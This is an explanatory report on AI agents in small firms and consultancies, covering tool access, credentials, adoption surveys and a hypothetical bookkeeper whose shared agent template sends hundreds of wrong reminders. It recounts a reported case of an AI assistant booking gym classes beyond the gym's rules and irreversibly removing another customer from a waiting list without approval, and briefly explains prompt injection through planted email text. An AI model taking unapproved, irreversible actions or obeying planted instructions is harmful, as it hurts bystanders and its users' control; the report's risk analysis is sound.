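# AI agents in small businesses and consultancies: adoption, incident risk and limits on tool access

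## What a business agent is and what it can reach

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps, choosing each step itself and acting on other software. Small firms (usually defined in Europe as those with fewer than 50 employees) now connect agents to their email, accounts, code and client files. So do consultancies, meaning firms that sell advice or professional services, from lone bookkeepers to the largest accounting networks. Agents appeal to these firms because they can send an invoice, while older AI could only draft one. But an agent can also send the wrong invoice in the firm's name before anyone checks it.

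An agent is built around a model, now nearly always a large language model, which is a program trained on a great deal of text. By itself, the model only takes in text and produces text. In a chatbot, a person types into a chat window, the model replies, and any further action is up to the person.

An agent also has tools, which are functions it can call to do things like send an email, post an invoice or delete a file. Each tool has a name and some blanks to fill in, such as an email's recipient and text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses programmer Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A short request can require several tools. In an example from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a summary of recent emails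 about an event, saved as a text file. The agent has to search the mailbox, retrieve messages and write the file to disk.

An agent's tool access is the set of tools, data and credentials it can use. Most tools that matter to a business need a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. (A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password.) An agent that has a delete tool and a credential that permits deletion has access to deletion, even if the owner writes "never delete anything" in its standing instructions. Pirch and colleagues point out that such text only guides the model, and later text can override it.

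Official definitions of "agentic AI" differ. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* explains that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several agents working together. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, applies "agentic AI" to one agent or many. The difference matters little to a small firm, because someone has to decide what the AI can access under either definition.

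### One run of an agent

In a hypothetical example, a client who runs a joinery business emails his 12-person bookkeeping consultancy to say that Harbour Café owes him for 14 hours of fitting work at the usual rate. The bookkeeper types to the agent, "Draft the invoice the joiner wants." The agent then goes through the same cycle that Pirch and colleagues trace for a less risky task, putting next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

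1. The runtime, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, assembles one long text. It contains the firm's standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, a description of every available tool, and the bookkeeper's request.
2. The model processes this text and puts out a tool call: search the mailbox for recent messages from the joiner. So far this is only more text. The runtime parses it and calls the mail service, presenting the mailbox token.
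3. The mail service returns the joiner's message. The runtime adds it to the end of the long text and passes the whole thing back to the model.
4. The next tool call looks up the last invoice to Harbour Café, because the email gives no rate. The ledger returns £45 an hour.
5. The model now puts out a call to create an invoice for £630. The runtime executes it with the accounting token. This is the first step that changes anything outside the conversation.
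6. The ledger returns an invoice number. The model can call another tool, perhaps the one that emails the invoice to the café, or end with a message that the draft is ready. The runtime also stops the loop after a set maximum number of steps.

The model doesn't access the ledger directly. It writes requests, and ordinary software with a credential carries them out, so a firm can narrow what an agent is able to do without changing the model. In the third step, the joiner's email went into the same text as the firm's own instructions. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing in all four agents they examined. This makes prompt injection possible, where an agent treats text planted in an email or document as an instruction.

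A chatbot would have left more of the work to the bookkeeper, who would have pasted in the email, looked up the rate, copied the chatbot's wording into the ledger, glanced at the total and pressed the button. These steps are chores, but they are also when a person sees the number. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized businesses, illustrates the difference with a business trip. A chatbot suggests an itinerary and a hotel, while an agent books the flight and the room and adds them to the calendar.

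In a case that made the Australian news in August 2026, an AI assistant reserved gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. A chatbot could only have explained how to join the list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026).

Between the two lies a range of settings. The OECD's paper on agents, in the account of the trade news site PPC Land, distinguishes four levels of autonomy in action:

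- the system recommends and a person acts;
- the system proposes an action and waits for approval;
- the system acts unless a person steps in;
- the system acts alone.

One product can sit at several of these levels, depending on what its user has ticked.

### How agents get into a small firm

Agents enter a firm least visibly as new features in software it already pays for. QuickBooks, Intuit's accounting software, includes an Accounting Agent in several subscriptions. According to Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features*, the agent groups bank transactions it can categorise with high confidence, and a bookkeeper can post them all with one click. It matches or posts others without being prompted, such as paychecks handled by QuickBooks' own payroll service. Some of this is closer to a fixed rule than to an agent choosing its steps. CFOtech UK reports that users of Xero, a competitor,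 must opt in to automatic bank reconciliation (matching bank transactions to entries in the books) for each bank account. With features like these, the vendor decides what the agent can do, and the firm can only turn it on or off.

People who like to tinker bring coding agents into a firm. Claude Code and OpenCode, two of the examples Pirch and colleagues give, can write software by working on files and running commands on a computer. The user doesn't have to be a programmer. Xero (2026) describes accountants and owners who explain a workflow in words and have AI generate the app. It puts custom apps at around 20% of the connections into its system, though it does not say how many of those an AI wrote. The user sets the permissions of both the agent and the app it writes. The agent generally works with the user's rights on the machine, including access to any password or key in a readable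 file. The app gets its own credential for the firm's accounts and keeps it after the coding session ends.

General agents connect to email, files and accounts at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business*, from May 2026, describes a package that an owner turns on and connects to QuickBooks, PayPal, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and other services. Existing permissions carry over, so an employee who cannot see a file in Google Drive cannot see it through the agent either. This protects a firm whose permissions are in order. But the agent's access is limited only by that of the person who connects the account, so there is no limit when that person is the owner. The announcement says that the user approves "before anything sends, posts, or pays", but it also offers to let the agent run end to end once the user is ready. Anthropic's *Claude for small business* confirms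 that the user chooses how often the agent stops for approval, and that work can run on a schedule.

An employee, rather than the owner, may connect the agent. PPC Land reports that Spain's data protection authority has coined the word "BYOAgentic" for employees who set up agents outside any formal process. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw make this easy. Pirch and colleagues note that OpenClaw needs account credentials and local files to do its work, and that users can extend it with add-ons from strangers.

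Finally, a firm can pay an outside consultant to build an agent. The consultant picks the tools and requests the credentials, and someone at the client grants them, often without a clear idea of what each one gives access to. The client's administrator formally sets the permissions but in practice follows the consultant's request, and a consultant who wants the agent to work on the first day has good reason to ask for broad access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. In one of their scenarios, a firm gives a purchasing agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and never reviews the permissions afterwards.

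Carelessness is only part of the reason agents get more access than they need. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs, but an agent's needs depend on what someone asks it to do. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of two requests about the same item in a software project. Commenting on the item requires permission to write, while summarising it requires only permission to read. Under least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its present task needs, the permissions would change between the two requests, but a busy owner grants both permanently.

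### What sets a small firm apart

Large companies run the same agents in greater numbers, but they also employ people to check what those agents can reach. The Cyber Readiness Institute wrote its guide for firms that may have "little or no in-house technical expertise".

The best official figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) conducted between August and December 2025. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that only 25% of businesses had a formal incident response plan and 31% had someone at board level responsible for cyber security. These figures cover businesses of every size but mostly describe small firms, because micro businesses make up 81% of the total and small ones 16%, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*. About a quarter of organisations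 that use AI or are considering it have security practices for its risks, according to NCC Group's *UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk*.

Shared logins are common, although the surveys are less representative of small firms. TechInformed's *WatchGuard survey finds password reuse and shadow AI among SMB employees* reports that, among 684 employees of organisations with 50 to 500 workers, 30% shared passwords and 64% used AI tools their employer had not sanctioned. WatchGuard sells security products and did not publish its sampling details. A six-person office is probably not much stricter, but the survey did not cover firms that small. *One in five workers share passwords externally* describes a UK survey in which a fifth of respondents had shared passwords outside their organisation, in some cases giving freelancers or IT providers logins for client portals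 and admin systems.

A shared login is riskier when an agent uses it, because the agent can reach everything that the login's other users can, and the ledger's history shows the same name whether a person or the agent made an entry. The Cyber Readiness Institute therefore tells owners to ask whether an agent has its own identity or uses theirs.

The owner of a small firm can usually open everything, and accounting software has made this convenient. In *Testimony of Henrietta Thomas*, Thomas (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that Xero, whose business customers mostly have between one and 20 employees, combines the ledger, live bank data, bills and payments, so a user can capture a bill, route it for approval and pay it from one screen. A larger company would split those jobs between people to guard against fraud and error. Where the owner does them all, an agent using the owner's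 login can too, provided it has the tools.

Backups are the last resort. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) advises medium-sized businesses to practise restoring from backups that are recent, tested and protected from deletion. This advice doesn't show how many firms do so. A firm with no IT staff has nobody to test its backups, and a backup doesn't protect the firm from an agent that can delete it using the owner's login.

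### The 12-person consultancy

The bookkeeping firm from the invoice example has all four weaknesses. It keeps the accounts of 40 clients. Its agent reads client email, drafts invoices and posts entries to the clients' ledgers. The owner connected the agent under her own login, which has full administrator rights in every ledger. After a few weeks without problems, she let it do routine work without approval.

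| System | Read | Change | Send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's email | All client messages and attachments | Drafts and folders | Email to anyone, in the firm's name | Messages |
| Ledgers of 40 clients | Bank transactions, balances, customers, suppliers | Entries, customer records | Nothing | Entries |
| Invoices and estimates | All, past and present | Amounts, dates, recurring schedules | Invoices, reminders and payment links to clients' customers | Invoices and estimates |
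| Payroll | Names, payslips, benefits | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Client documents | Receipts, contracts, bank statements | File contents and names | Links to outsiders | Files |

The firm is fictional, but its accounting powers are close to what vendors sell. Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* describes tools that let users create, update, send and delete invoices by conversation, and that also cover payment links and payslip history. It says every action remains "reviewable and human-verified". Xero is testing an agent that works through each client's month-end and makes manual journal entries, for the accountant to review and accept.

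The job needs much less access than the table lists. Permission to read the mail, create drafts and post entries would be enough. The agent got the rest through the owner's login, and she could have withheld much of it. Intuit's *Change your team's admin access* shows how a bookkeeping firm assigns roles client by client, and Intuit lets administrators grant viewing, creating, editing and deleting rights separately. Nobody has asked her to do this, and with 40 clients it would take an afternoon.

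The agent cannot pay a bill or run payroll, because the firm has connected no tool for either. Intuit lists running payroll as a future feature. But with one login, the agent can already read the pay records of the clients' employees. If each client has ten employees, that is 400 people, none of whom work for the consultancy.

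## How many small firms use agents, and how fast the number is growing

Headlines about AI adoption don't distinguish between firms that use any AI, firms that use agents, and firms whose agents act without a person checking. An official survey would count both the 12-person bookkeeping firm with the unsupervised agent and a café that had ChatGPT write last week's menu as AI users. About a quarter of American firms used some form of AI by late 2026. The share of small firms using agents was probably a few per cent, though the evidence is thin. Surveys offer little evidence of how many firms let an agent act unchecked.

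### Firms that use any AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share answering yes ranged from 17% to 20%, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

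The national figure then rose faster. It was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 19.5% in early May 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a data consultant's tabulation of every round of the survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the same survey by firm size, averaging six rounds at a time. In the six rounds to early October, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, as did 21.1% of those with five to nine, 22.1% of those with 10 to 19, 23.8% of those with 20 to 49 and 40.7% of those with 250 or more.

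Small firms must account for nearly all of the national rise because there are so many of them. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). Even if AI use among the other 5% had risen by 20 percentage points, that would have added only one point to a national rate that rose by seven. The smallest firms showed no significant change up to May, probably because the rise was still too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

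British figures show a similar rise. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of firms with ten or more employees using at least one AI technology rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, it was 28%. Much of this use is limited. AI-using firms with ten or more employees had an average of 1.6 AI technologies, up from 1.4 in 2023, and only 10% of them described their use as extensive. Among very small firms that use AI, 17% reported extensive use.

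The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reports higher figures for firms in its region. In August 2026, 61% of service firms used AI, up from 40% a year earlier, and 51% of manufacturers did, up from 26% (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). The bank did not count firms that used AI only to search for information.

Consultancies use AI more than most firms do. Allen puts the share at about 33% in American professional services at the end of 2025, compared with 18% for all firms. That sector includes accountants, lawyers and management consultants, but also engineers and computer services firms, and the published data don't separate these groups.

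### Why the figures disagree

Other surveys report far higher AI use among small firms than the Census does. ColoradoBiz's *Small business AI adoption grows, boosts revenue survey finds* (2026) reports that 82% of more than 500 employers surveyed by the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council, an advocacy group, used AI. KESQ's *3/4 of small businesses don't trust AI for basic tasks* (2026) reports a share of 74% from a survey by Bluevine, which sells banking services to small firms, but that figure includes firms still testing AI.

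The choice of sample can explain a gap this large. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports an OECD survey of about 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. Online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten sent the questionnaire to their business customers, and 61% of those who replied used AI. In the OECD's official statistics for 2025, the share was 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. Bianchini and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the sample, since firms that sell through digital platforms are already comfortable with software, and they warn against treating their results as representative.

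The wording of the question matters almost as much. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", so a builder who used it to write job adverts could fairly answer no. It then changed the question to cover any business function. Allen's growth figures imply that about 10% of firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and 17.3% said yes to the new one two months later. In manufacturing the rate more than doubled, because factories often use AI in the office before using it on the production line.

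The old question could easily mislead. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used figures released in November 2025 to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11%, and it described adoption at the largest companies as falling sharply. Less than a year later, about 40% of those companies reported using AI in response to the broader question. The two figures are not comparable, but AI use has clearly risen within the new series.

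On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. Willison wondered whether this would confuse respondents, but so far it seems not to have. In Kent Applied's table, the figure was 24.6% in the last round under the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% under the new one.

Some surveys also count firms that only plan to use AI, which raises their figures. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of small firms in a 2024 credit survey were using AI or planning to. The Census Bureau's two-week window lowers its figure by missing occasional users, though probably only a few. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 British firms with at least five employees, only about one in ten AI-using firms used it monthly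 or less often.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Weighting the same responses by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. The 18% figure describes the typical firm, which is tiny, while the 32% figure is closer to the experience of the typical worker, whose employer is usually much larger.

Allen compares three estimates from late 2025 that seem contradictory but measure different things. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A household survey found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code, for work. An Atlanta Fed survey of executives estimated that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that used AI. Companies with 250 or more employees made up 27% of the executives' sample but only 0.9% of American firms, so the 78% is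 much more useful for describing where Americans work than for estimating AI use in a six-person office. Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the share of businesses using AI.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of their firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so a firm that reports using AI may use it very little. Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as an effort to improve efficiency. In a small firm, the owner may instead underreport it because they don't know what staff do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, five percentage points more than the share of firms that reported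 using it in a business function.

| Estimate | Who answered | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | US firms of all sizes | Firms using AI in any business function |
| 32% (the same paper) | The same firms | The same answers, weighted by employment |
| 35% (ONS) | UK firms with ten or more employees | Firms using at least one AI technology |
| 61% (Bianchini and colleagues) | Small and medium-sized customers of online platforms | Firms using at least one AI application |
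| 74% (KESQ) | 942 US small-business owners and financial decision-makers | Firms using or testing AI |
| 78% (Allen) | US executives | Firms using AI, weighted by employment |
| 82% (ColoradoBiz) | More than 500 small employers | Firms using AI |

Only about 20,000 of the 200,000 firms contacted in each round of the Census survey reply, according to Allen, and around a tenth of those answer "do not know" to the AI question. The published rate is too high if owners who like computers are more willing to complete questionnaires, and too low if heavy users of AI are too busy to reply. A bias that stays the same from round to round would not change the trend, which is a good reason to trust the seven-point rise more than the exact rate.

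Payment records avoid this problem because they show what firms bought, without relying on survey answers that firms may skip or exaggerate. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks small firms' payments to AI services from 2019 to 2025, using account data with customers' identities removed. But this method misses free tools, AI features inside software firms already subscribe to, and subscriptions on the owner's personal card. Free tools alone are a substantial omission, since DSIT found that 27% of British firms using AI had spent nothing on it in 2024.

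In Bluevine's survey, 74% of owners were using or testing AI, but its customer data show only one in ten active account holders using at least one AI tool. The survey and the accounts cover different groups of firms, and some customers presumably pay for AI from another bank account. Even so, free tools would have to be extremely popular to explain the gap. More likely, the survey counted many people who had only tried a chatbot. Like the surveys, the account data show AI use growing, with the number of Bluevine customers using it up 50% in the six months to March 2026.

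### Firms that use agents

The clearest official figure on agents is old, coming from a DSIT phone survey of British firms between February and May 2025. The survey found that 16% of firms used AI and that 7% of those used what it called agentic AI, or about 1% of all firms with five or more employees. The estimate is based on 59 firms, some of which were only trialling the technology. About two-thirds of the 59 had bought a ready-made system.

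Even this 1% may include firms that didn't have an agent in the sense used here. DSIT also held 100 longer interviews, in which few people knew the term "agentic AI" and very few could define it. In the main survey, 13% of the firms reporting agentic AI said they had used it for more than two years. That would mean they started before spring 2023, when agents built on language models were hardly used outside research. Among firms using or planning to use AI, reported use of agentic AI was also oddly high in the industry group covering farming, mining, manufacturing and energy, at 12% compared with 5% across all sectors. Perhaps some of these respondents were thinking of automated machinery.

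Other errors lower the figure. A bookkeeper whose accounting software gained an agent in an update may not think of it as one. DSIT's interviewers also asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, and DSIT acknowledges that this misses tools employees had adopted on their own.

The OECD survey is more recent, with answers collected between late 2025 and early 2026. In its sample, 61% of firms used AI. Of these, Bianchini and colleagues class 5% as "Explorers", which experiment with customised or advanced AI, and 3.6% as "Champions", which use customised or agentic AI across most of the business. Champions therefore make up about 2% of all the firms surveyed, and the two groups together about 5%. The combined figure overstates the share of firms that use agents, because a firm with a custom program for predicting demand can be an Explorer without having any agent.

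The firms that had agents mainly used them for work with several steps, such as managing bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns. The sample again limits the conclusions, because the firms were recruited through digital platforms and about three-quarters of the answers behind the classification came from Japan.

The large official surveys do not count agents. The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), which includes a special supplement on AI, mentions "virtual agents" only in a list of examples of AI. It asks about the use of AI in 15 business functions, from sales to legal compliance, but not whether the AI can take actions. The ONS tracks language models, image tools, machine learning and robotics, but has no category for agents.

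Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes a Census Bureau plan to move three questions about AI into the regular survey, though apparently none is about agents. One covers the use of generative AI, and the other two cover AI's effects on the number of employees and on new employees.

### Whether agent use is growing

Agent use is almost certainly growing, but any estimate of the rate is a guess. The British and OECD surveys used different questions and covered different kinds of firm, so the 1% in one and the 2% in the other don't show that use doubled.

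DSIT's survey contains some evidence of growth before 2025. Of the firms using agentic AI, 53% had started within the past year and another 16% were still piloting it. Taken at face value, about two-thirds of the users were new, so the number had roughly tripled in a year. That calculation leaves out firms that tried an agent and gave up, and the sample of 59 firms is small enough that the number could easily have only doubled.

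Among firms that used AI or intended to, 5% had agentic AI and a further 13% planned to adopt it. If all those planning to adopt it had done so, about 4% of all British firms with five or more employees would have had agents. Of 50 firms that DSIT asked about their plans to adopt agentic AI, only 24% expected to do so within a year, and another 27% within two years.

Roughly 2% to 4% of firms with fewer than ten employees may have agents in 2026. The ONS found that 28% of firms this size use AI. If 7% of those AI users have agents, as in DSIT's survey, that is 2% of all firms this size. If the proportion of AI users with agents has doubled since early 2025, the figure is 4%. Doubling is plausible because packages aimed at small firms, such as Anthropic's, appeared only after DSIT's interviews. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as having an agent. Intuit can make an agent available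 to every subscriber to a QuickBooks plan with one update. Counting all of those subscribers could make the estimate several times higher, although many of them would not have decided to use an agent.

### Agents that act without a check

No official survey measures how many firms let agents act without a person checking, but DSIT found that 2% of British firms using AI, or about 0.3% of all firms, applied no human input or checking to its output. Another 10% applied only a little. The 2% covers every kind of AI, not just agents, and the firms that told interviewers they skipped the checks tended to be occasional users of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

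An Ipsos survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, reported in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, gives a somewhat higher figure for American workers. Half of the workers at small businesses used AI, and 6% of those, or about 3% of all small-business workers, used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. The 3% can't be converted into a share of firms, and some of these workflows probably follow fixed rules, such as forwarding every email that contains the word "invoice", with no agent choosing the steps.

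The Census supplement suggests a loose upper limit on the share of firms with unsupervised agents. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66% of firms using AI used it only to help employees with tasks. That leaves at most a third, or about 6% of all American firms in the winter of 2025–26, that had handed a task to AI or created a new one for it. Most firms with unsupervised agents should be in that 6%, which also includes many firms whose AI does work that someone then reviews.

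In Bluevine's survey, 22% of owners were completely confident that AI could do low-level tasks without supervision, a share well above these figures. Owners can say this in a survey without acting on it, and someone who would let AI sort customer enquiries may still want to see every invoice.

A firm can also move from one group to the other in seconds. The bookkeeper in the earlier example let her agent act alone after a few weeks without problems, by changing one setting. And a firm may say that a human checks everything even if that person approves the agent's work with barely a glance. Most businesses told DSIT's interviewers that someone always reviewed AI's output, but they usually let the person using the AI decide how, and only a few had a set procedure.

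### What drives small firms and what holds them back

Small firms mostly adopt AI to save time. Among the British firms that used AI, planned to or were considering it, 65% told DSIT that they wanted greater efficiency or productivity, while 12% mentioned competition. More firms express concern about competitors when asked directly. Half of the firms in the OECD survey thought they risked falling behind if they didn't use AI more. The share was about three-quarters among AI users and 44% among the rest, though Bianchini and colleagues point out that using AI may make owners more aware of the competition.

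Trying AI is cheap, and adoption rarely starts with a plan. One tiny London company told DSIT its adoption was "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary". In the Ipsos survey, 19% of small-business workers said employees exploring tools on their own had mostly driven adoption at their workplace, while 11% credited direction from the organisation. This helps explain why use can spread quickly among firms with no technology budget.

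Among British firms with no plans to adopt AI, 81% told DSIT that they had not identified a use for it, and 59% said that they lacked the skills. For many of them this is reasonable, since a roofer with two employees and a paper diary, for example, has little for an agent to connect to. Only 23% of all the firms in DSIT's survey named cost as an obstacle, and the ONS found that between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on their size, said that cost had recently prevented or delayed their adoption of AI.

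Firms that already use AI worry about data security, privacy and accuracy. In Bluevine's survey, 33% of owners cited data security or privacy as a barrier to deeper use, up from 23% a year earlier, and 31% distrusted AI's accuracy. Nearly half of the workers in the Ipsos survey also cited privacy or security. Only about one in ten had been offered formal training, so many must work out for themselves which client files they can safely give to an AI.

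These worries discourage firms more from using agents than from using chatbots. DSIT found that 32% of firms faced significant barriers to implementing agentic AI, compared with 18% for tools that generate text. One architecture practice asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. An architect can check a drawing before it leaves the office, but if an agent sent out its own work, the practice would have to settle who would be liable before switching it on.

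## How consultancies use agents and install them for clients

Consultancies use agents in their own work, as the 12-person bookkeeping firm does. They also choose, set up and maintain agents for clients who lack the skills to do it themselves. A consultancy that misconfigures its own agent puts its clients' files at risk, and the same mistake in an agent it installs for clients can be repeated in dozens of businesses.

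### What the large firms claim

In January 2026, McKinsey's chief executive, Bob Sternfels, said on a podcast that the firm had 40,000 people and 20,000 agents. At a trade show in Las Vegas that month, he put the number of agents closer to 25,000, which the firm later confirmed, according to IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future*. Either McKinsey had added thousands of agents within a few weeks or the podcast figure was imprecise. PwC reportedly has 25,000 agents, and EY reportedly plans to have 100,000 by 2028.

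Announcements by PwC and EY, two of the Big Four accounting and consulting networks along with Deloitte and KPMG, are hard to reconcile with those totals. PwC (2025) put its worldwide portfolio at just over 250 agents, in an announcement about the agents it develops with Google Cloud. EY describes the "experimentation and development of over 50,000 agents" in nine months, which presumably includes many that people tried once and abandoned. But EY started with four agents when it added them to its audit software in April 2026, according to Claw Times.

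All of these figures could be accurate, because the firms have no common unit for counting agents. EY's four audit agents serve 130,000 auditors. If each auditor saved a personal copy of each agent with slightly different instructions, EY could report half a million agents without automating any more work.

Marc Jeschonneck, who leads the overhaul of EY's audit work, objects to counting agents. According to Método Viral's *EY uses AI agents to transform auditing and learning*, he thinks anyone who builds thousands of agents has probably misunderstood the technology, and he prefers a small set that share their capabilities. His view is sensible, but it is awkward for a firm that advertises 50,000 agents. EY also aims to have agents supporting every audit activity by 2028. This target has a similar weakness, because an agent can support an activity without making the audit better or cheaper.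 EY concedes that it is too early to measure the full impact.

The definition of an agent also changes from one survey to the next. Accounting Today's *Agentic AI deployments more than doubled over 2025* reports that the share of organisations in a KPMG poll that had deployed agents fell from 42% to 26% in one quarter of 2025. KPMG thought people might have changed their minds about what an agent is. That seems a more likely explanation than over a third of users switching their agents off.

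Evidence of value is weaker than the counts suggest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of companies around the world, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But these answers are personal impressions and cover every kind of AI, including chatbots.

### What the agents do

EY's four audit agents do fairly modest work. One is a general assistant, and the others search documents, summarise them and handle administrative tasks. EY plans to add one that reviews auditors' work papers and another that helps document reconciliations. Agents that mostly read can't make mistakes such as sending a wrong invoice, but they can still have access to a lot of data. The software covers 160,000 audits and processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year, according to *EY Rolls Out Agentic AI in Assurance* (Bramwell, 2026).

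KPMG is giving its staff more freedom to build AI agents. In May 2026 it agreed to put Anthropic's Claude inside Digital Gateway, the platform its staff use to deliver work to clients, and to give all 276,000 employees access. *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the hope that a tax partner could build an agent in minutes instead of weeks. Rema Serafi, KPMG's head of US tax, expects client-facing staff to build their own tools within a year or two, without going through a separate technology team.

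The weeks of waiting are annoying, but they give someone time to ask which files the agent needs and whether it should be able to change them. Without that stage, a tax partner at a large firm is in much the same position as the bookkeeper who connected an agent under her own login. KPMG trains staff to check what AI gives them. They may need it, since Serafi said that only 5% of 1.4 million interactions between KPMG staff and AI had produced meaningful outcomes. That figure came from research into people who use AI as a partner in reasoning, so the other 95% weren't necessarily failures.

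A six-person practice cannot run programmes like these. The American figures on AI use in professional services include chatbots, so they are a poor measure of agent use. A small accounting practice generally relies on the agents built into its software and has no team to test them on dummy data, so the first test is likely to be on a real client's books. A solo lawyer has a similar problem. An agent told to find a good confidentiality clause in past work may return one from another client's contract with that client's name still in it.

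### How one setup reaches many clients

Small firms often rely on outsiders for technology. In the OECD's survey of firms that use online platforms, Bianchini and colleagues found that 29% hired outside consultants or experts to fill gaps in their digital skills, 24% relied on friends and family, and 21% asked generative AI. The 29% covers all digital work, from websites to payroll software. Only about 3% of AI users cited experts when asked how they had brought AI into the business. Most AI users had simple off-the-shelf tools, which need little setup. An agent connected to a mailbox, a ledger and a file store needs much more, so consultants probably play a larger part in installing agents.

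Consultancies' clients are poorly placed to check the work. Only 13% of the firms surveyed regularly reviewed which staff could see what, and 7% had an outside expert assess their security at least once a year. The access a consultant sets up is therefore likely to stay in place.

Consultants also have good reason to install much the same agent for every client. The Big Four now sell multi-year contracts to run parts of a client's business, such as finance or money-laundering checks, using agents they have already built and tested. Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026) explains that this spreads the cost of development over many clients. PwC wants such contracts to bring in 20% to 25% of its global advisory revenue. Sole practitioners can also save time by reusing an agent, which might take a week to build for one client and an hour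 to copy for the next.

Suppose the bookkeeper is so pleased with her own agent that she offers to set up her 40 clients with a different kind of agent that chases late payments, and 25 accept.

1. She builds the first agent for the joiner. It looks through his ledger for unpaid invoices and emails reminders to his customers. The requests for approval keep interrupting her tests, so she turns them off.
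2. The agent works, and she saves its setup as a template. This contains the standing instructions, the list of tools and the permissions. It also contains the approval setting, which is still off.
3. For each of the other 24 clients, she copies the template and changes the business name and the ledger. The client signs in and clicks "allow". The template requests permission to delete invoices, because the joiner once had a duplicate to remove, so all 25 agents can now delete invoices.
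4. The agents run overnight, when no client is there to sign in. She therefore keeps all 25 clients' tokens in one online account, which serves as the credential store.
5. In March, the joiner asks for earlier reminders. She changes "30 days" to "14 days" in the instructions, forgetting that all 25 agents read the same file. Most of the other clients give their customers 30 days to pay.
6. If each client has 20 unpaid invoices between 14 and 30 days old, the agents send 500 reminders that night. Most of them demand money that isn't due.

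The bad instruction reaches everyone at once. She can correct it with one edit, but she can't recall the emails. The unnecessary permission to delete may not cause trouble as quickly, but it takes longer to remove because it is in 25 separate copies, and correcting the template fixes only the agents she has yet to install. The credential store is dangerous even if every agent works perfectly, because anyone who gets into that one account can open 25 ledgers. A client who leaves is still exposed unless someone cancels the token.

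The error is also hard to notice. Each client hears from a few irritated customers and may assume that its own records are wrong. The bookkeeper is asleep, and nobody else can see that the same thing has happened 25 times.

A shared setup can make it more likely that many clients have serious trouble at once without raising the risk to any one of them. Suppose a setup has a 4% chance of causing serious trouble in a given year. If 25 owners each set up an agent independently, an average of one a year will have serious trouble, and there is practically no chance that all 25 will in the same year. If all 25 share one setup that fails for everyone or for no one, the average is still one a year, but each year there is a 96% chance that none has trouble and a 4% chance that all 25 do.

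A competent consultant should do better than 4%, and she can fix a fault found at one client at the others before it does harm. The joiner may therefore be safer with her template than with his own attempt. The bookkeeper bears the risk of a bad year, when a firm of 12 people has to repair 25 sets of books while taking calls from the owners. A Big Four firm can test an agent far more thoroughly, but may also install it at far larger clients.

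### What a consultancy has to lose

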